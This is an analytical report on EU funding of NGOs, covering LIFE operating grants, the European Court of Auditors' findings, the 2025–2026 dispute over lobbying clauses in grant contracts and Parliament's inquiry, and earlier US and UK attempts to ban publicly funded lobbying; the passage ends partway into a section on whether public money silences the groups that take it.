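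Evaluators score the yearly application out of 60, giving equal weight to its fit with the framework, the quality of the work program, and the group's management and budget. A group needs 35 points to pass. CINEA then funds the groups that passed, in the order evaluators ranked them at the framework stage, until the money runs out.

The budget is €14.5 million a year, and CINEA expects to sign 30 to 35 framework agreements. If every group with an agreement won a grant, the average grant would be about €410,000 to €480,000. A grant may cover at most 70 percent of a group's eligible costs and may not exceed €700,000. CINEA's *EU funding available for supporting NGOs* gives the same two limits for the 2024 round.

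The group declares only its staff costs, and the Commission adds 50 percent to cover rent, travel and all other costs. If a network plans to spend €500,000 on staff, its eligible costs are €750,000. It can receive up to 70 percent of that, €525,000, and must find the other €225,000 itself. It normally gets 60 percent of the grant, €315,000, in advance and the rest after the year ends.

At the end of the year the Commission recalculates the grant from the network's actual staff costs. If those were €400,000, the grant falls to €420,000 and the final payment to €105,000. If they were only €280,000, the grant falls to €294,000 and the network has to return €21,000 of its advance. The network must keep records of its staff costs and its work, and the Commission can reduce the grant if the network did the work badly or broke the agreement.

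The 70 percent limit matters most to small groups, because the €700,000 ceiling applies instead once a group's staff costs exceed about €667,000. A group with a €2 million payroll would get less than a quarter of its eligible costs from LIFE, so it could survive without the grant more easily than the network in the example.

The timetable is hard on groups without savings. CINEA plans to announce results in January 2027 and sign the yearly grants between February and April. The advance is due within 30 days of the agreement taking effect, so a group whose financial year starts on January 1 may have to pay its staff for several months before any money arrives.

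LIFE gives officials more discretion than the Older Americans Act, which distributes most of its money by formula. LIFE also has a political purpose. By law, its grants support groups "involved in the development, implementation and enforcement of Union legislation and policy" on the environment, and the groups' work must comply with EU policy interests and priorities. A group that wanted the EU to abandon environmental policy would have little chance of a grant, though a funded group can still argue that a particular law is too weak or badly designed.

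The work program may not describe specific activities aimed directly at EU institutions, their members or their staff. This rule followed a dispute over lobbying clauses in earlier grant agreements. According to the European Commission, the groups themselves decide whether to approach the institutions and what to tell them. The Commission lets them display the European flag and the LIFE logo on their main website, next to a statement that the views are their own, but they need written approval to use either one anywhere else.

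### The auditors' €7.4 billion

The LIFE grants are a tiny part of what the EU gives to NGOs. The best-known total, €7.4 billion for 2021 to 2023, comes from *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* (special report 11/2025) by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The Court looked at spending on internal policies, which excludes foreign aid, and examined a random sample of 90 recipients.

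| Route | Amount, 2021–2023 | Who chose the recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from the Commission | €3.4 billion | Commission departments and agencies |
| From the Commission through partner bodies, mainly for youth and education | €1.4 billion | The partner bodies |
| European Social Fund Plus, for jobs and social inclusion | €2.2 billion | National and regional authorities |
| Asylum, Migration and Integration Fund | €0.4 billion | National and regional authorities |

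The Commission accounted for €4.8 billion of the €7.4 billion and the member states for €2.6 billion. The total was less than 4 percent of all the spending the auditors examined. Only €261 million, or about 3.5 percent of the €7.4 billion, was operating grants reserved for NGOs. The rest mostly paid for defined work such as training courses, research and help for migrants. Funding for lobbying was therefore far below €7.4 billion, although project grants can also pay for advocacy and operating grants pay for much else.

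The auditors themselves did not trust the total. Many of the problems arise because recipients of Commission money label themselves as NGOs. The Commission checks that they are private and non-profit, but not whether a government controls their board or whether they serve their members' commercial interests. The database wrongly listed eight of 30 direct recipients in the sample as NGOs. One was a national research institute whose highest governing body consisted entirely of government representatives. Another provided technical services to the textile and cosmetics industries and told the auditors that it was not an NGO.

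The auditors also found 70 bodies missing from the count because the Commission's accounting system did not identify them as NGOs, though other registers did. More than 70,000 recipients, over 90 percent of those paid, had left the question of whether they were NGOs blank because it was optional.

Money that passed through partner bodies was even harder to follow. The Commission's public database recorded €1.36 billion in funding for Erasmus+ (the EU's education program) and the European Solidarity Corps as going to NGOs, because the partners that distributed it counted as NGOs. The auditors checked three of these partners and found that only 10 percent of their money had reached NGOs. If the same was true of all such partners, more than €1.2 billion of the €7.4 billion went to other kinds of recipient. But partners that are not NGOs also pass money to NGOs, and the Commission did not track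 how much.

The member states' figures were no better. EU law does not require them to record how much NGOs receive. Germany and France supplied no figures, so the auditors estimated them from lists of recipients. Eight other countries reported contracting no money to NGOs. About a quarter of member states define "NGO" in law, and their definitions differ.

The database could show the wrong amount even when the recipient was right. In one case it showed €317 million when the Commission had contractually committed €549 million, because the Commission entered the commitment year by year. The Commission updates the database only once a year, so a grant made in January can take almost a year and a half to appear. A law adopted in 2024 requires a single website for all EU recipients from 2028, which should help if the recipients are correctly classified.

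The auditors' evidence on advocacy is much narrower. Their sample included two LIFE operating grants that paid for advocacy aimed at policymakers. One grant agreement listed meetings with members of the European Parliament and senior Commission representatives, but the Commission's public funding portal did not mention the meetings. Both recipients had registered as lobbyists, and no law required anyone to disclose the advocacy in their grants, but the auditors thought such a sensitive use of public money called for more openness. The two cases show that the practice existed, but not how common it was. In May 2024, the Commission told its staff that grant agreements should not require recipients to lobby EU institutions, which was too late for the auditors to test whether staff complied.

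The report came out in April 2025, during a political fight over environmental groups. eNCA's *EU funding of NGOs 'too opaque', auditors find amid political storm* quotes Laima Andrikienė, who led the audit, as saying "We are not talking about peanuts here." In *Setting the record straight*, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2025) replied for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU that most of the criticisms would apply equally to companies and consultancies with EU grants. Her reply is fair for late updates and missing second-level recipients, which affect everyone in the database. But the criticism of undisclosed advocacy applies more to operating grants, which few companies receive.

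### Who wins the grants

The European Court of Auditors also found that a few NGOs received much of the money. From 2014 to 2023, 30 of more than 4,400 directly funded NGOs got €3.3 billion, over 40 percent of the total. In environment and climate policy, the top 30 of 300 recipients got 52 percent. The figures include research institutes with very large grants, so they do not show whether the EU favors powerful lobbies. Political scientists have tried to answer that question with data on the groups.

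Beckstrand and Mahoney (2011) used newly released funding records to build a database of 1,164 civil-society groups that the Commission had funded between 2003 and 2007. They reasoned that a Commission seeking balance would spread the money across countries and interests. They found that groups organized at the EU level received more support, and so did groups that promoted a European identity, democracy and civic engagement, or exchange between cultures. Groups in western Europe received significantly more than those in the newer member states of central and eastern Europe. The database left out groups that had applied and failed, and those that had never applied.

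In *Assessing the Effects of European Union Funding of Civil Society Organizations*, Persson and Edholm (2018) compared funded and unfunded groups among 7,889 organizations from the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists list their activities and finances. They used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics at once. They argued that funding makes participation more equal only if it goes to underrepresented interests and helps them take part.

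The Commission funded underrepresented interests, but it also funded groups that were already overrepresented, which made participation more unequal. Funded groups were significantly more likely to have access to formal channels such as consultative bodies, though it is hard to know how much of this access resulted from the funding. An organization that already sits on an expert committee hears about grants early and knows what the Commission wants, so access may also lead to funding.

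*Why more needs to be done to help weaker organisations* (Michele Crepaz and Marcel Hanegraaff, 2019) compares organizations that won EU money with those that applied and failed. They surveyed organizations in the Transparency Register in 2016 and got 290 replies, a response rate of 38.7 percent. Of the organizations that replied, 172 had applied for EU money since 2015, and 52 had won it. After accounting for differences such as type of organization and country, they found that a rich organization was almost twice as likely to win as a poor one. An organization with a record of successful applications was more than twice as likely to win as one with little or no experience.

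The journal version, *The funding of interest groups in the EU* (2020), concluded that these results call into question whether EU funds redistribute influence. With only 52 winners, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because a group that can afford a grant writer will produce a better 90-page proposal than one that cannot. Crepaz and Hanegraaff also suggest that a small Commission staff saves effort by choosing recipients that need little supervision. In their survey, the most common explanation for success was that the project matched EU objectives (37 percent), and the most common for failure was too much competition (55 percent).

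A larger study, *European union funding of interest groups* (2025), qualifies this conclusion. It used a survey of almost 2,500 organizations in eight countries and at the EU level. Rich and experienced groups again won funding more often. But NGOs also had an advantage over other types of group, especially in policy areas that business dominates, and the money was less concentrated in the older member states than earlier work had suggested.

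These findings fit together if the EU favors NGOs when awarding grants but the strongest NGOs usually win them. Funding would then narrow the gap between environmental groups and the chemical industry while widening the gap between large and small environmental groups. The political scientist Rosa Sanchez Salgado argues that without EU money, business and large organizations would have an even greater advantage. She is probably right about business, but her point about large organizations is weaker because they are also the most likely to win grants.

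None of these studies can provide much evidence about people who have no organization, because a group appears in a lobbying register only after somebody has found the time and money to set it up. The Commission has one cheap way to help such people organize, through the very small grants that a 2024 law introduced, which require less paperwork from applicants.

### Distance from the people represented

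Critics say that Brussels groups know the Commission better than they know the citizens they speak for. A citizen who worries about air pollution might join a local association that belongs to a national federation, which in turn belongs to a European network. The citizen's views pass through all three organizations before the network's staff meet the Commission, and the citizen may not know that the network exists.

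The political scientist Alex Warleigh studied NGOs in 2001, when the Commission hoped they would bring citizens closer to the EU. He found that staff ran the groups with little involvement from supporters, most of whom did not want a bigger role. This weakens the idea that NGOs teach citizens to take part in European democracy, but it does not show that the groups misrepresent anyone, because people may sensibly leave the details of, say, chemicals law to specialists they trust.

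Under the 2026 LIFE call, a network can meet the three-country requirement with member organizations but not with individual members. A group with 200,000 individual supporters in one country would not qualify unless it also had a structure and activities in two others. Only the network can claim costs, and it may not pass any of the grant on to others. These rules make the money easier to supervise, but they also keep it with the organization furthest from local members.

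A network that depends on the EU for most of its income also has less need to recruit members. Of the 51 bodies in its sample for which the European Court of Auditors could obtain financial information, more than 85 percent got most of their money from public sources, and for half the EU budget was the main source. By contrast, Sanchez Salgado found that most Brussels-based groups received EU funds but got the largest share of their income from private contributions. The two samples are very different, since the auditors' included many small education projects outside Brussels. Private contributions also do not necessarily come from members, and a foundation or a company can be as distant from citizens as the Commission is.

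*European union funding of interest groups* found that groups received EU funding more often when they treated representing members as a core function and their members influenced internal decisions. Commission officials may look for these practices, or well-run groups may also write better applications. Either way, the finding is some evidence against the claim that EU money goes mainly to groups with no real membership.

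The criticism that Brussels networks are remote from ordinary members also applies to business. A small bakery is about as far removed from the Brussels food-industry federation as a retired nurse is from her environmental network. But the bakery's national association pays dues to the federation and can leave, so the federation has a financial reason to respond to the association's concerns. A publicly funded network needs some substitute for that pressure, such as having its member organizations elect the board.

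### When the health grants stopped

A grant program gives groups little protection against losing their funding. EU4Health, the EU health program for 2021 to 2027, had paid the running costs of European health NGOs, but in 2025 the Commission issued no call for operating grants. The program continued to fund other work. Without a call, groups could not apply for operating grants and had no score to appeal against.

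One of the groups affected was the European Patients' Forum, which represents patients' organizations and had received EU4Health operating grants. A project grant is a poor replacement because it does not pay for staff to answer the Commission's consultations on subjects outside the project. A group that loses its operating grant has to cut its general work, use its reserves or find another funder.

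Patients' groups often take money from drug companies as well as from the EU, as the Forum does. A hypothetical group might receive €600,000 from the EU, €600,000 from drug companies and €300,000 from elsewhere. If it lost the EU money and nothing else changed, the industry's share of its income would rise from 40 to 67 percent. The Commission would then hear from a patients' group that depends much more on the firms whose products the EU regulates.

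Health groups were unusually exposed to funding cuts because so few of them share the money. The European Court of Auditors counted only 89 NGOs with direct EU health funding between 2014 and 2023, and the top 30 received 94 percent of it. When officials stop this funding, few other groups remain to represent health interests in Brussels. By contrast, consumer and environmental bodies that the EU pays to help write technical standards, including those for artificial intelligence, have a separate legal basis for their funding.

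Other groups have lost operating grants too. According to The Good Lobby's *The defunding of EU civil society and think tanks* (2026), which cites an investigation by Politico, the Commission cut millions of euros in funding for established pro-EU think tanks and advocacy groups under CERV, its program for citizens, equality, rights and values. A few months earlier, MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to Hungary's Viktor Orbán, had accused the Commission of using CERV to fund groups that shared its wish for deeper European integration. The Good Lobby, itself an advocacy group, believes the accusation led to the cuts. The timing is consistent with that, but tougher competition or a change in priorities could also explain them.

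### The 2028–2034 budget

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets, and the current one ends in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034 in which LIFE would no longer be a separate program. Its work would move into a new European Competitiveness Fund and into plans that each member state would negotiate with the Commission. EU4Health would also become part of the competitiveness fund.

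Much of LIFE's spending on nature and clean energy could continue under these plans, but the operating grants are more vulnerable because they rely on a specific provision in LIFE's law. In a much larger fund for industry and technology, environmental groups would need a new provision, and they would compete for attention with companies that have far more lobbyists. National plans are even less suited to funding a network meant to work in many countries at once.

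The Commission has proposed a larger budget for funding groups that work on rights and democracy. It would combine CERV with its culture and media program in a new program called AgoraEU, with a budget of about €8.6 billion. About €3.6 billion of that would go to CERV's successor, more than double CERV's current budget of about €1.55 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The proposal does not say how much of this would pay for operating grants, and the recent cuts under CERV happened without any change in the law.

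The European Commission's Strategy for Civil Society of November 2025 describes "long-term, predictable, and sufficient funding" as the key to groups' independence. The Commission quotes the strategy in its LIFE call, but the call offers a one-year grant and a two-year framework that provides no money.

In October 2026 the budget was still under negotiation. The member states must agree on it unanimously and Parliament must consent. The rules of each new program are negotiated separately. If there is no agreement on the budget by the end of 2027, the treaties keep that year's spending limits in force. That would keep the EU budget as a whole from stopping suddenly, but it would not require the Commission to issue another call for operating grants.

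## The charge that governments pay groups to lobby for official policy

Right-wing members of the European Parliament accuse the Commission of using LIFE grants to buy lobbying for its own environmental laws. This is a version of the self-lobbying charge, that a government funds groups to press for what it already wants. American critics developed the charge in the 1980s, and it has since led to attempts in Washington, London and Brussels to ban the practice.

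### The charge at its strongest

The economists James Bennett and Thomas DiLorenzo (1985) made this charge against the US government in *Destroying Democracy*, a book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They traced federal grants and contracts to unions and to consumer, environmental and older people's groups, most of which wanted the federal government to spend or regulate more. Christopher Snowdon (2012) made a similar case about Britain in *Sock Puppets*, a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. A sock puppet is a false name that someone uses to praise himself online, and Snowdon thought state-funded campaigning charities served officials in the same way.

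Part of the objection is a matter of conscience, because people can refuse to join a campaign they dislike but cannot refuse to pay the taxes that fund it. American critics often quote Thomas Jefferson's law on religious freedom in Virginia, which called it "sinful and tyrannical" to make a man pay to spread opinions he does not believe. Taken literally, this principle rules out too much, because every government spends money defending policies that some taxpayers hate. The objection is stronger when the government funds a charity, because voters cannot remove the charity's director and may not know who pays her, whereas they know that a minister speaks for the government and can remove him.

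Snowdon worried more about governments manufacturing demand for their own policies. Suppose a health ministry wants a higher tax on alcohol and expects voters to object. It gives a charity £200,000 to raise awareness of the harm from drinking. The charity publishes a survey, appears on the news and tells a parliamentary committee that the government is doing too little. The minister can then present the tax as a response to public concern. Legislators think the ministry and the charity are independent sources, even though the ministry funded the charity.

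Snowdon argued that state-funded charities usually campaign for causes without wide public support, such as foreign aid or restrictions on drinking, and often ask for more money for themselves and their departments. His best-known figure, that 27,000 British charities got over three-quarters of their income from the state, is poor evidence about campaigning because many charities earn public money by running care homes and other services. Snowdon himself did not call every state-funded charity a sock puppet. His institute took donations from British American Tobacco, and one of his main examples was the anti-smoking charity ASH. The donations do not refute his argument, but they illustrate why readers want to know who funds the arguments they read.

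The last part of the charge concerns the separation of powers. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament can amend or reject them. If the Commission can also pay groups to lobby the Parliament, it has a second way to influence legislation. In a debate in January 2025, Niclas Herbst, the German who chairs the Parliament's Budgetary Control Committee, complained that taxpayers pay officials, who use taxpayers' money to pay groups, who lobby members whom taxpayers also pay (European Parliament transcript, *EU-finansiering genom LIFE-programmet av enheter som bedriver lobbyverksamhet vid EU-institutionerna*, 2025). His Czech colleague Tomáš Zdechovský asked the left whether they would like the Commission to hire groups close to the hard-right Patriots for Europe to lobby on migration. This is a fair test, because anyone who defends a funding power has to accept that opponents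 may one day control it.

### What would prove it

Critics often conflate three accusations that need different evidence: that the funder ordered the lobbying, that it chose groups that already agreed with it, and that it paid for lobbying it did not direct.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it | What would be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The funder ordered the lobbying | Officials wrote the lobbying tasks, asked for them, or refused to pay without them | The group is secretly working for the government |
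| The funder selected groups that agreed with it | Groups with other views lost despite equally good applications | Every group may be sincere, but public money tilts the debate |
| The funder paid for lobbying it did not direct | Budgets or work plans include lobbying that the group chose for itself | Perhaps nothing, if the law allows it and the public can see it |

To prove that a government manufactured demand for its own policy, a critic also has to show what the group would have done without the money. The unions behind the National Council of Senior Citizens wanted Medicare years before the council ran a federal jobs program, so the grants cannot have created that demand, though they may have made it more prominent.

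An ordinary grant contract can make it hard to tell whether a government has ordered lobbying or only paid for it. Suppose an environmental network promises in its work program to meet six members of Parliament before a vote on pesticides. Once the Commission approves the program and attaches it to the contract, the network is obliged to hold those meetings, even though no official asked for them. If plans with precise targets also score better than vague ones, applicants will learn to promise a specific number of meetings, and the Commission will have rewarded lobbying that it didn't order.

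### What the LIFE contracts contained

In May 2024, before the public knew that there was a problem, the Commission issued guidance for all its spending programs on what grants should not require or pay for. The guidance made "avoidance of any reputational risk" a guiding principle for grant competitions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU funding to NGOs lacks transparency, says EU watchdog*. Officials then reviewed existing contracts and invited LIFE recipients to propose changes. Piotr Serafin, the budget commissioner, later admitted that the guidance came out of Parliament's questions during the discharge, its yearly review of how the Commission has spent the budget. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, criticized the guidance in *False alarm* (2025) as a concession to the political right.

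The public dispute began on January 22, 2025, when the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the Commission had paid environmental groups for years to lobby for the Green Deal, its program of climate and environmental laws. Parliament held its debate the same day. Monika Hohlmeier, a German member of the center-right European People's Party (EPP), said contracts specified the number and content of amendments groups should seek. She also said the groups' funded plans included suing farmers and companies and sending mass emails to members who disagreed with them. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, a Dutch liberal, objected that hardly anyone present had seen the contracts. Members could at first read them only in a special room, under supervision and without their phones, according to the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz.

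Serafin told the Parliament that it was "inappropriate" for some departments to have signed agreements that obliged groups to lobby its members. In his closing speech he said the clauses had required "very detailed specific activities" aimed at particular members or Commission departments. The Commission's lawyers considered the clauses legal. He also defended the grants and said the Commission had no plans to cut them.

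On April 1, 2025, the Commission described the same facts but put more of the responsibility on the groups. It acknowledged "undue lobbying activities" but said they appeared in work programs the groups had submitted. The next day, a spokesman said the Commission did not want people to think it obliged groups to lobby particular members, according to Euronews' *Commission denies singling out NGOs in green funding row* (2025). Serafin later wrote that the Commission "did not instruct nor require" lobbying, according to Transparency International EU's *Open letter to EU Parliament Conference of Presidents*, a campaign document.

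Serafin's two statements can both be true if the groups wrote the promises and the contracts then made them binding. The EU's auditors found some support for this. Tomasz Kokot, who worked on their report, said that the lobbying appeared in plans that applicants draw up, and that the auditors had no "hard evidence" that officials had demanded it, according to Euronews (2025). But the auditors looked at only two LIFE operating grants, and an official's suggestion by telephone would not appear in either file. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch EPP member, said in the debate that Commission officials had worked on the communication campaigns of a network they funded during the fight over a law on restoring nature. If documented, that would come closer to government direction than anything in a work program.

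The German newspaper *Die Welt* later published details of several contracts. Aktuálně.cz repeats three of its examples:

- HEAL, a health and environment group, received €700,000. Its plan for the year included 50 to 80 tweets and meetings with four to six members of Parliament before votes on chemicals.
- ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, received €350,000 and planned to challenge the permits of German coal plants so as to raise the "financial and legal risk" of running them.
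- Friends of the Earth received €700,000 for work that included opposing a trade agreement with South America and meeting officials of the Commission's trade department.

Aktuálně.cz tells the HEAL story under the heading "700 thousand euros for 80 tweets". The heading is unfair, because an operating grant helps pay for an organization's whole year, and the tweets were one way to show that it had worked. The ClientEarth contract is harder to defend to a skeptical taxpayer, since a German who worked at one of those plants was helping pay for the case against it. A supporter could answer that companies must obey environmental law and that somebody has to take them to court when they don't.

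Critics use the Friends of the Earth contract more than any other example, but it fits the self-lobbying charge worst. The environment department was funding a group that wanted to stop the trade agreement, which was official Commission policy. If the department chose the group for that reason, it was using public money against another department's policy. Even if it did not, the Commission was funding a group that opposed what the Commission as a whole wanted.

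These contracts leave little doubt that the Commission paid for lobbying. This was foreseeable from the purpose that LIFE's law sets for the grants, and the remaining complaint is that the public could not see the details. The evidence that the Commission ordered the lobbying is much weaker and rests mainly on Serafin's use of the word "oblige".

The most plausible of the serious accusations is that the Commission selects groups that share its aims. LIFE requires the groups' work to comply with EU policy priorities, although Euronews (2025) notes that the grant conditions do not require applicants to share those aims. In the January debate, two members said the money went to a wider range of groups than the critics implied. Mohammed Chahim, a Dutch socialist, said LIFE also funded transport and pesticide organizations whose positions the Commission disliked. Martin Hojsík, a Slovak liberal,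 said the Commission also paid farmers' and industry groups that lobbied it, including the farm lobby Copa-Cogeca. Funding both sides answers the charge of bias only if the Commission funds them on similar terms, and neither man gave figures.

### The Parliament investigates

The critics wanted a formal committee of inquiry. Parliament has set up only seven, by Transparency International EU's count, for scandals such as Dieselgate. On June 19, 2025, the leaders of the political groups agreed instead to a smaller working group inside the Budgetary Control Committee, according to *EU MEPs launch controversial NGO scrutiny group* by the campaign monitor Civic Space Watch. In *ECR welcomes compromise on NGO transparency*, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a party group to the right of the EPP, claimed credit and said that the working group would also examine "private entities involved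 in advocacy activities". But the working group's first meeting, on November 26, concentrated on environmental groups.

The Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens boycotted the inquiry. Campaign groups, both funded and unfunded, had asked them to do so in a published letter (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2025, *Joint civil society letter calling for boycott of NGO scrutiny working group*). One member who left, the Romanian Vlad Vasile-Voiculescu, had wanted the inquiry to cover every kind of recipient, give all political groups full access to the documents and involve the auditors. He said that taking part would legitimize a "witch-hunt", according to Agence Europe's *First meeting of European Parliament working group on NGO funding*. Human Rights Watch, also a campaign group, used almost the same words in *EU Right-Wing Lawmakers Target Civil Society* (2025). The European Economic and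 Social Committee, an official advisory body, was milder. Its *Statement on the Establishment of the European Parliament's Scrutiny Working Group* supported scrutiny in principle but objected to singling out civil society.

Five of the nine members came from the EPP, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's working group to investigate NGO funding has been launched*. Four of them (Herbst, Gotink, Hohlmeier and Zdechovský) had already criticized the contracts in the January debate. They were hardly neutral, and the boycott left few members who might have questioned witnesses from the opposite point of view. But members who had made the accusation also had good reason to publish proof of it, so their failure to find any is more convincing than the same result would have been from the groups' supporters.

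Gotink complained that Transparency International had gone behind his back to ask his party to remove him from the inquiry, and that some funded groups had blocked the release of their contracts, according to Brussels Signal's *Transparency International pressured party to remove MEP demanding transparency on EC contracts* (2025). If he is right about the contracts, those groups weakened their own case. A group that calls its lobbying legitimate has little reason to hide it, except perhaps for legal plans that an opponent in court could use.

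Outside the working group, Parliament was less hostile to the grants than the inquiry suggested. Table.Media's *NGO contracts* (2025) reported that the Budgetary Control Committee expressed "deep concern" about the design of some LIFE contracts in April 2025, with broad support. But proposals to make groups repay their money failed. A challenge to the funding lost by one vote in the Environment Committee, according to Daniel Freund, a German Green who opposes the inquiry.

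On April 29, 2026, the full Parliament rejected amendments against the groups' funding and advocacy in that year's discharge report. *European Parliament Defends Democracy Again as Majority Rejects Renewed Attacks* (2026) puts the majority at 418 or more of about 720 members. This is the only count, and it comes from the European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group that receives EU money. The adopted text notes that the Commission's 2024 review found no breaches of the law. Two weeks later a right-wing majority extended the working group's term by six months, according to Brussels Report, an opinionated news site. The same article says at least €7 billion is at issue. That is roughly the auditors' total for all NGO funding over three years, whereas LIFE's operating grants came to about €15 million a year.

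### The report of November 2026

Gotink and Carlo Fidanza, an Italian ECR member, completed their report on November 12, 2026. The working group adopted it later that month, but the full Parliament has not.

They did not establish that the Commission had ordered lobbying, and they found no breach of the law. They wrote that the files allowed no "clear and definitive conclusions" on whether the groups had spent the money properly. They could not measure how much of the money had paid for lobbying or what effect it had on any law. Their remaining criticism was that some contracts described lobbying in so much detail that a reader might think the Commission "requires, rewards or controls" it. Gotink had already told a hearing in February that the question was whether the practice was politically undesirable, not whether it was illegal.

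They also called the relationship between the Commission and the groups "highly symbiotic", because the lobbying plans matched the Commission's aims almost exactly year after year. One would expect such a match if officials gave orders, but also if they picked like-minded groups or if both sides wanted cleaner rivers. To tell these explanations apart, the working group would have had to compare successful applications with rejected ones, but the published accounts describe only signed contracts.

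Newspapers disagree about how many contracts the inquiry examined.

| | Aktuálně.cz | La Verità |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts examined | 28 | 119 |
| Subjects | LIFE, 2022–2025 | 56 environmental, 63 on migration |
| Contracts with the disputed content | 27 | 63 (37 environmental, 26 on migration) |
| What the content was | Lobbying or advocacy toward EU institutions among the aims | Clauses that carried a "reputational risk" |
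| Value | About €13 million for all 28 | €41.3 million for the 63 |

*La Verità*, an Italian daily sympathetic to the inquiry, attributes the larger count to the final report. But *Il Giornale*'s "Soldi Ue alle ong. E agli avvocati anti-rimpatri" attributes it to a separate dossier that the ECR and Fidanza's party drew from the working group's material. If *Il Giornale* is right, the two counts come from different documents with different purposes. The 28 LIFE contracts could be among the 56 environmental ones, but neither newspaper says so. Migration contracts account for €21.6 million of the €41.3 million, which explains much of the gap.

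*La Verità* is also wrong to call all 119 contracts operating grants, because one of its migration examples is a grant of about €1.56 million for a single project that runs from March 2024 to February 2027.

The smaller count is better evidence about LIFE, but it covers only part of the program. If LIFE awarded about €15 million in operating grants every year from 2022 to 2025, the 28 contracts represent roughly a fifth of the money. Twenty-seven of them mention lobbying or advocacy, as one would expect from a program that pays groups to help develop EU policy. The 19 that refer to European elections deserve more attention, because the count does not distinguish a voter guide from a campaign against a party.

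Gotink and Fidanza found no breach but recommended barring organizations that lobby EU or national institutions from EU funding for five years. They also want the EU to phase out operating grants. The ban would go well beyond the problem that Serafin described. A network that paid for all its lobbying from donations would still lose its grant for planting trees. If the rule applied to every recipient, it would also exclude Copa-Cogeca and many companies. If it applied only to NGOs, it would restrict only one side in most arguments about regulation.

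The funded groups replied that their accusers had failed to prove the allegations but were pursuing them anyway. Patrick ten Brink, who heads the European Environmental Bureau, said in its *Two years of allegations, still no evidence* (2026) that politicians could not investigate their own allegations, fail to prove them and then use them to take away funding. After the vote, the Bureau's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026) noted that even *De Telegraaf* now accepted that the inquiry had found no hard evidence of instructions from the Commission. The Bureau also asked why a small environmental budget attracted more scrutiny than the up to €10 billion in public money planned for AI data centers. Freund called the inquiry a "purely ideological project".

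The Bureau is right that its critics failed to prove the central accusation. But its reply does not address how the Commission chooses which groups to fund, and the absence of legal violations does not answer the objection that the Commission should fund a wider range of opinion.

The Bureau also cites press reports that groups have come under pressure to remove references to advocacy from their applications. Such reports are not enough to measure how far public money changes what groups say. But if the pressure is real, the 2024 guidance may have made lobbying less visible in the contracts without reducing it, even though the auditors wanted openness.

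### Earlier attempts at a ban

American and British governments had already tried to stop the practice, and they ran into the problem of whether a ban should cover only the grant money or everything the recipient does.

In January 1983 President Reagan's budget office proposed a rule that would have restricted more than the use of grant money for advocacy. If a group used an employee, an office or a machine partly for political advocacy, it could not have charged any of the cost to a federal grant. A group that spent $1,000 on a photocopier and used it for advocacy a tenth of the time could not have charged even the $900 share for its other work. To be safe, it would have needed a second copier, and perhaps a second office and director. Large charities might have managed that, but small ones would have had to choose between the grant and the advocacy.

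Charities objected, and so did defense contractors, because the administration planned similar rules for them. The budget office withdrew the proposal within weeks. It tried again that November and issued the final rule in April 1984. The present limits on lobbying with grant money descend from that rule, which left groups free to lobby with other money. The rule did not satisfy the critics, since Bennett and DiLorenzo published their book the following year.

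After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, Republican Representatives Ernest Istook, David McIntosh and Robert Ehrlich proposed that most groups with federal grants could spend no more than 5 percent of their nonfederal budget on political advocacy, which they defined to include some lawsuits against the government. Under the proposal, a charity that spent $2 million of federal money and $1 million of its own each year could have spent up to $50,000 on advocacy. Tax law at the time let a charity of that size spend up to $300,000 on lobbying alone, if it chose the fixed limits.

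The House passed the measure in August 1995 as part of a spending bill. The Senate refused to accept it, and the measure's supporters spent the autumn attaching it to other bills in the budget fight that led to a government shutdown. Congress dropped the measure and enacted only Senator Simpson's narrower rule, which made AARP run its jobs program through its foundation.

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress does not have to subsidize lobbying. A year later, in *FCC v. League of Women Voters*, it struck down a law that barred public broadcasters with federal grants from airing editorials, partly because the law kept them from using even private money to do so. A limit on private spending like Istook's would therefore have faced a serious challenge in court.

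Britain's attempt came directly from Snowdon's argument. In February 2016 the Cabinet Office, citing research by the Institute of Economic Affairs, announced a standard clause for government grants. From May, it would bar recipients from using grant money to try to influence Parliament, the government or political parties. The clause was milder than Istook's measure because it did not restrict private money, but its wording was so broad that a university scientist with a grant to study floods might have broken it by telling the environment ministry what she had found.

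Scientists and charities protested. The government first promised to exempt research funding, then suspended the clause a few days before it was due to take effect. In December 2016 it published new grant standards that bar recipients from using grants for paid lobbying but let them give evidence to parliamentary committees and answer public consultations. The standards also forbid using a grant to help one part of government challenge another on matters outside the grant's purpose. A similar rule might have barred the EU's environment department from funding work against the trade agreement.

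Like the proposal that failed in 1995, Gotink and Fidanza's five-year exclusion would penalize groups for lobbying with their own money. The working group cannot impose the exclusion. According to Civil Society Europe, the Budgetary Control Committee could vote on the report without amendments and pass it to the leaders of the political groups. A binding rule would have to go into the laws for the 2028–2034 budget, which are still under negotiation.

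## Whether public money silences the groups that take it

Critics of the LIFE contracts thought that public money made groups lobby too much, while other critics fear that groups will lobby too little because they will not attack a government that pays their staff. Toje's *State capture of civil society* asks whether political control of their funding has kept Norwegian aid organizations from criticizing the state. It quotes a reply from Atle Sommerfeldt, the head of Norwegian Church Aid, which received more government money than any other aid organization in 2011. Sommerfeldt said that researchers had not managed to show specifically how the state had affected the organizations' work.

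Researchers in several countries have tried to measure whether public money silences the groups that take it. Their results conflict, partly because they counted different things and partly because groups that get public money differ from groups that don't to begin with.

### Two rival predictions

The silence hypothesis is that dependence on public money makes a group advocate less. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) cites case studies that support it. According to one, some large Black churches in Chicago were passive during the civil rights movement because they depended on Mayor Daley, who used War on Poverty money, intended by Washington to give poor people a voice, to weaken dissent among the clergy.

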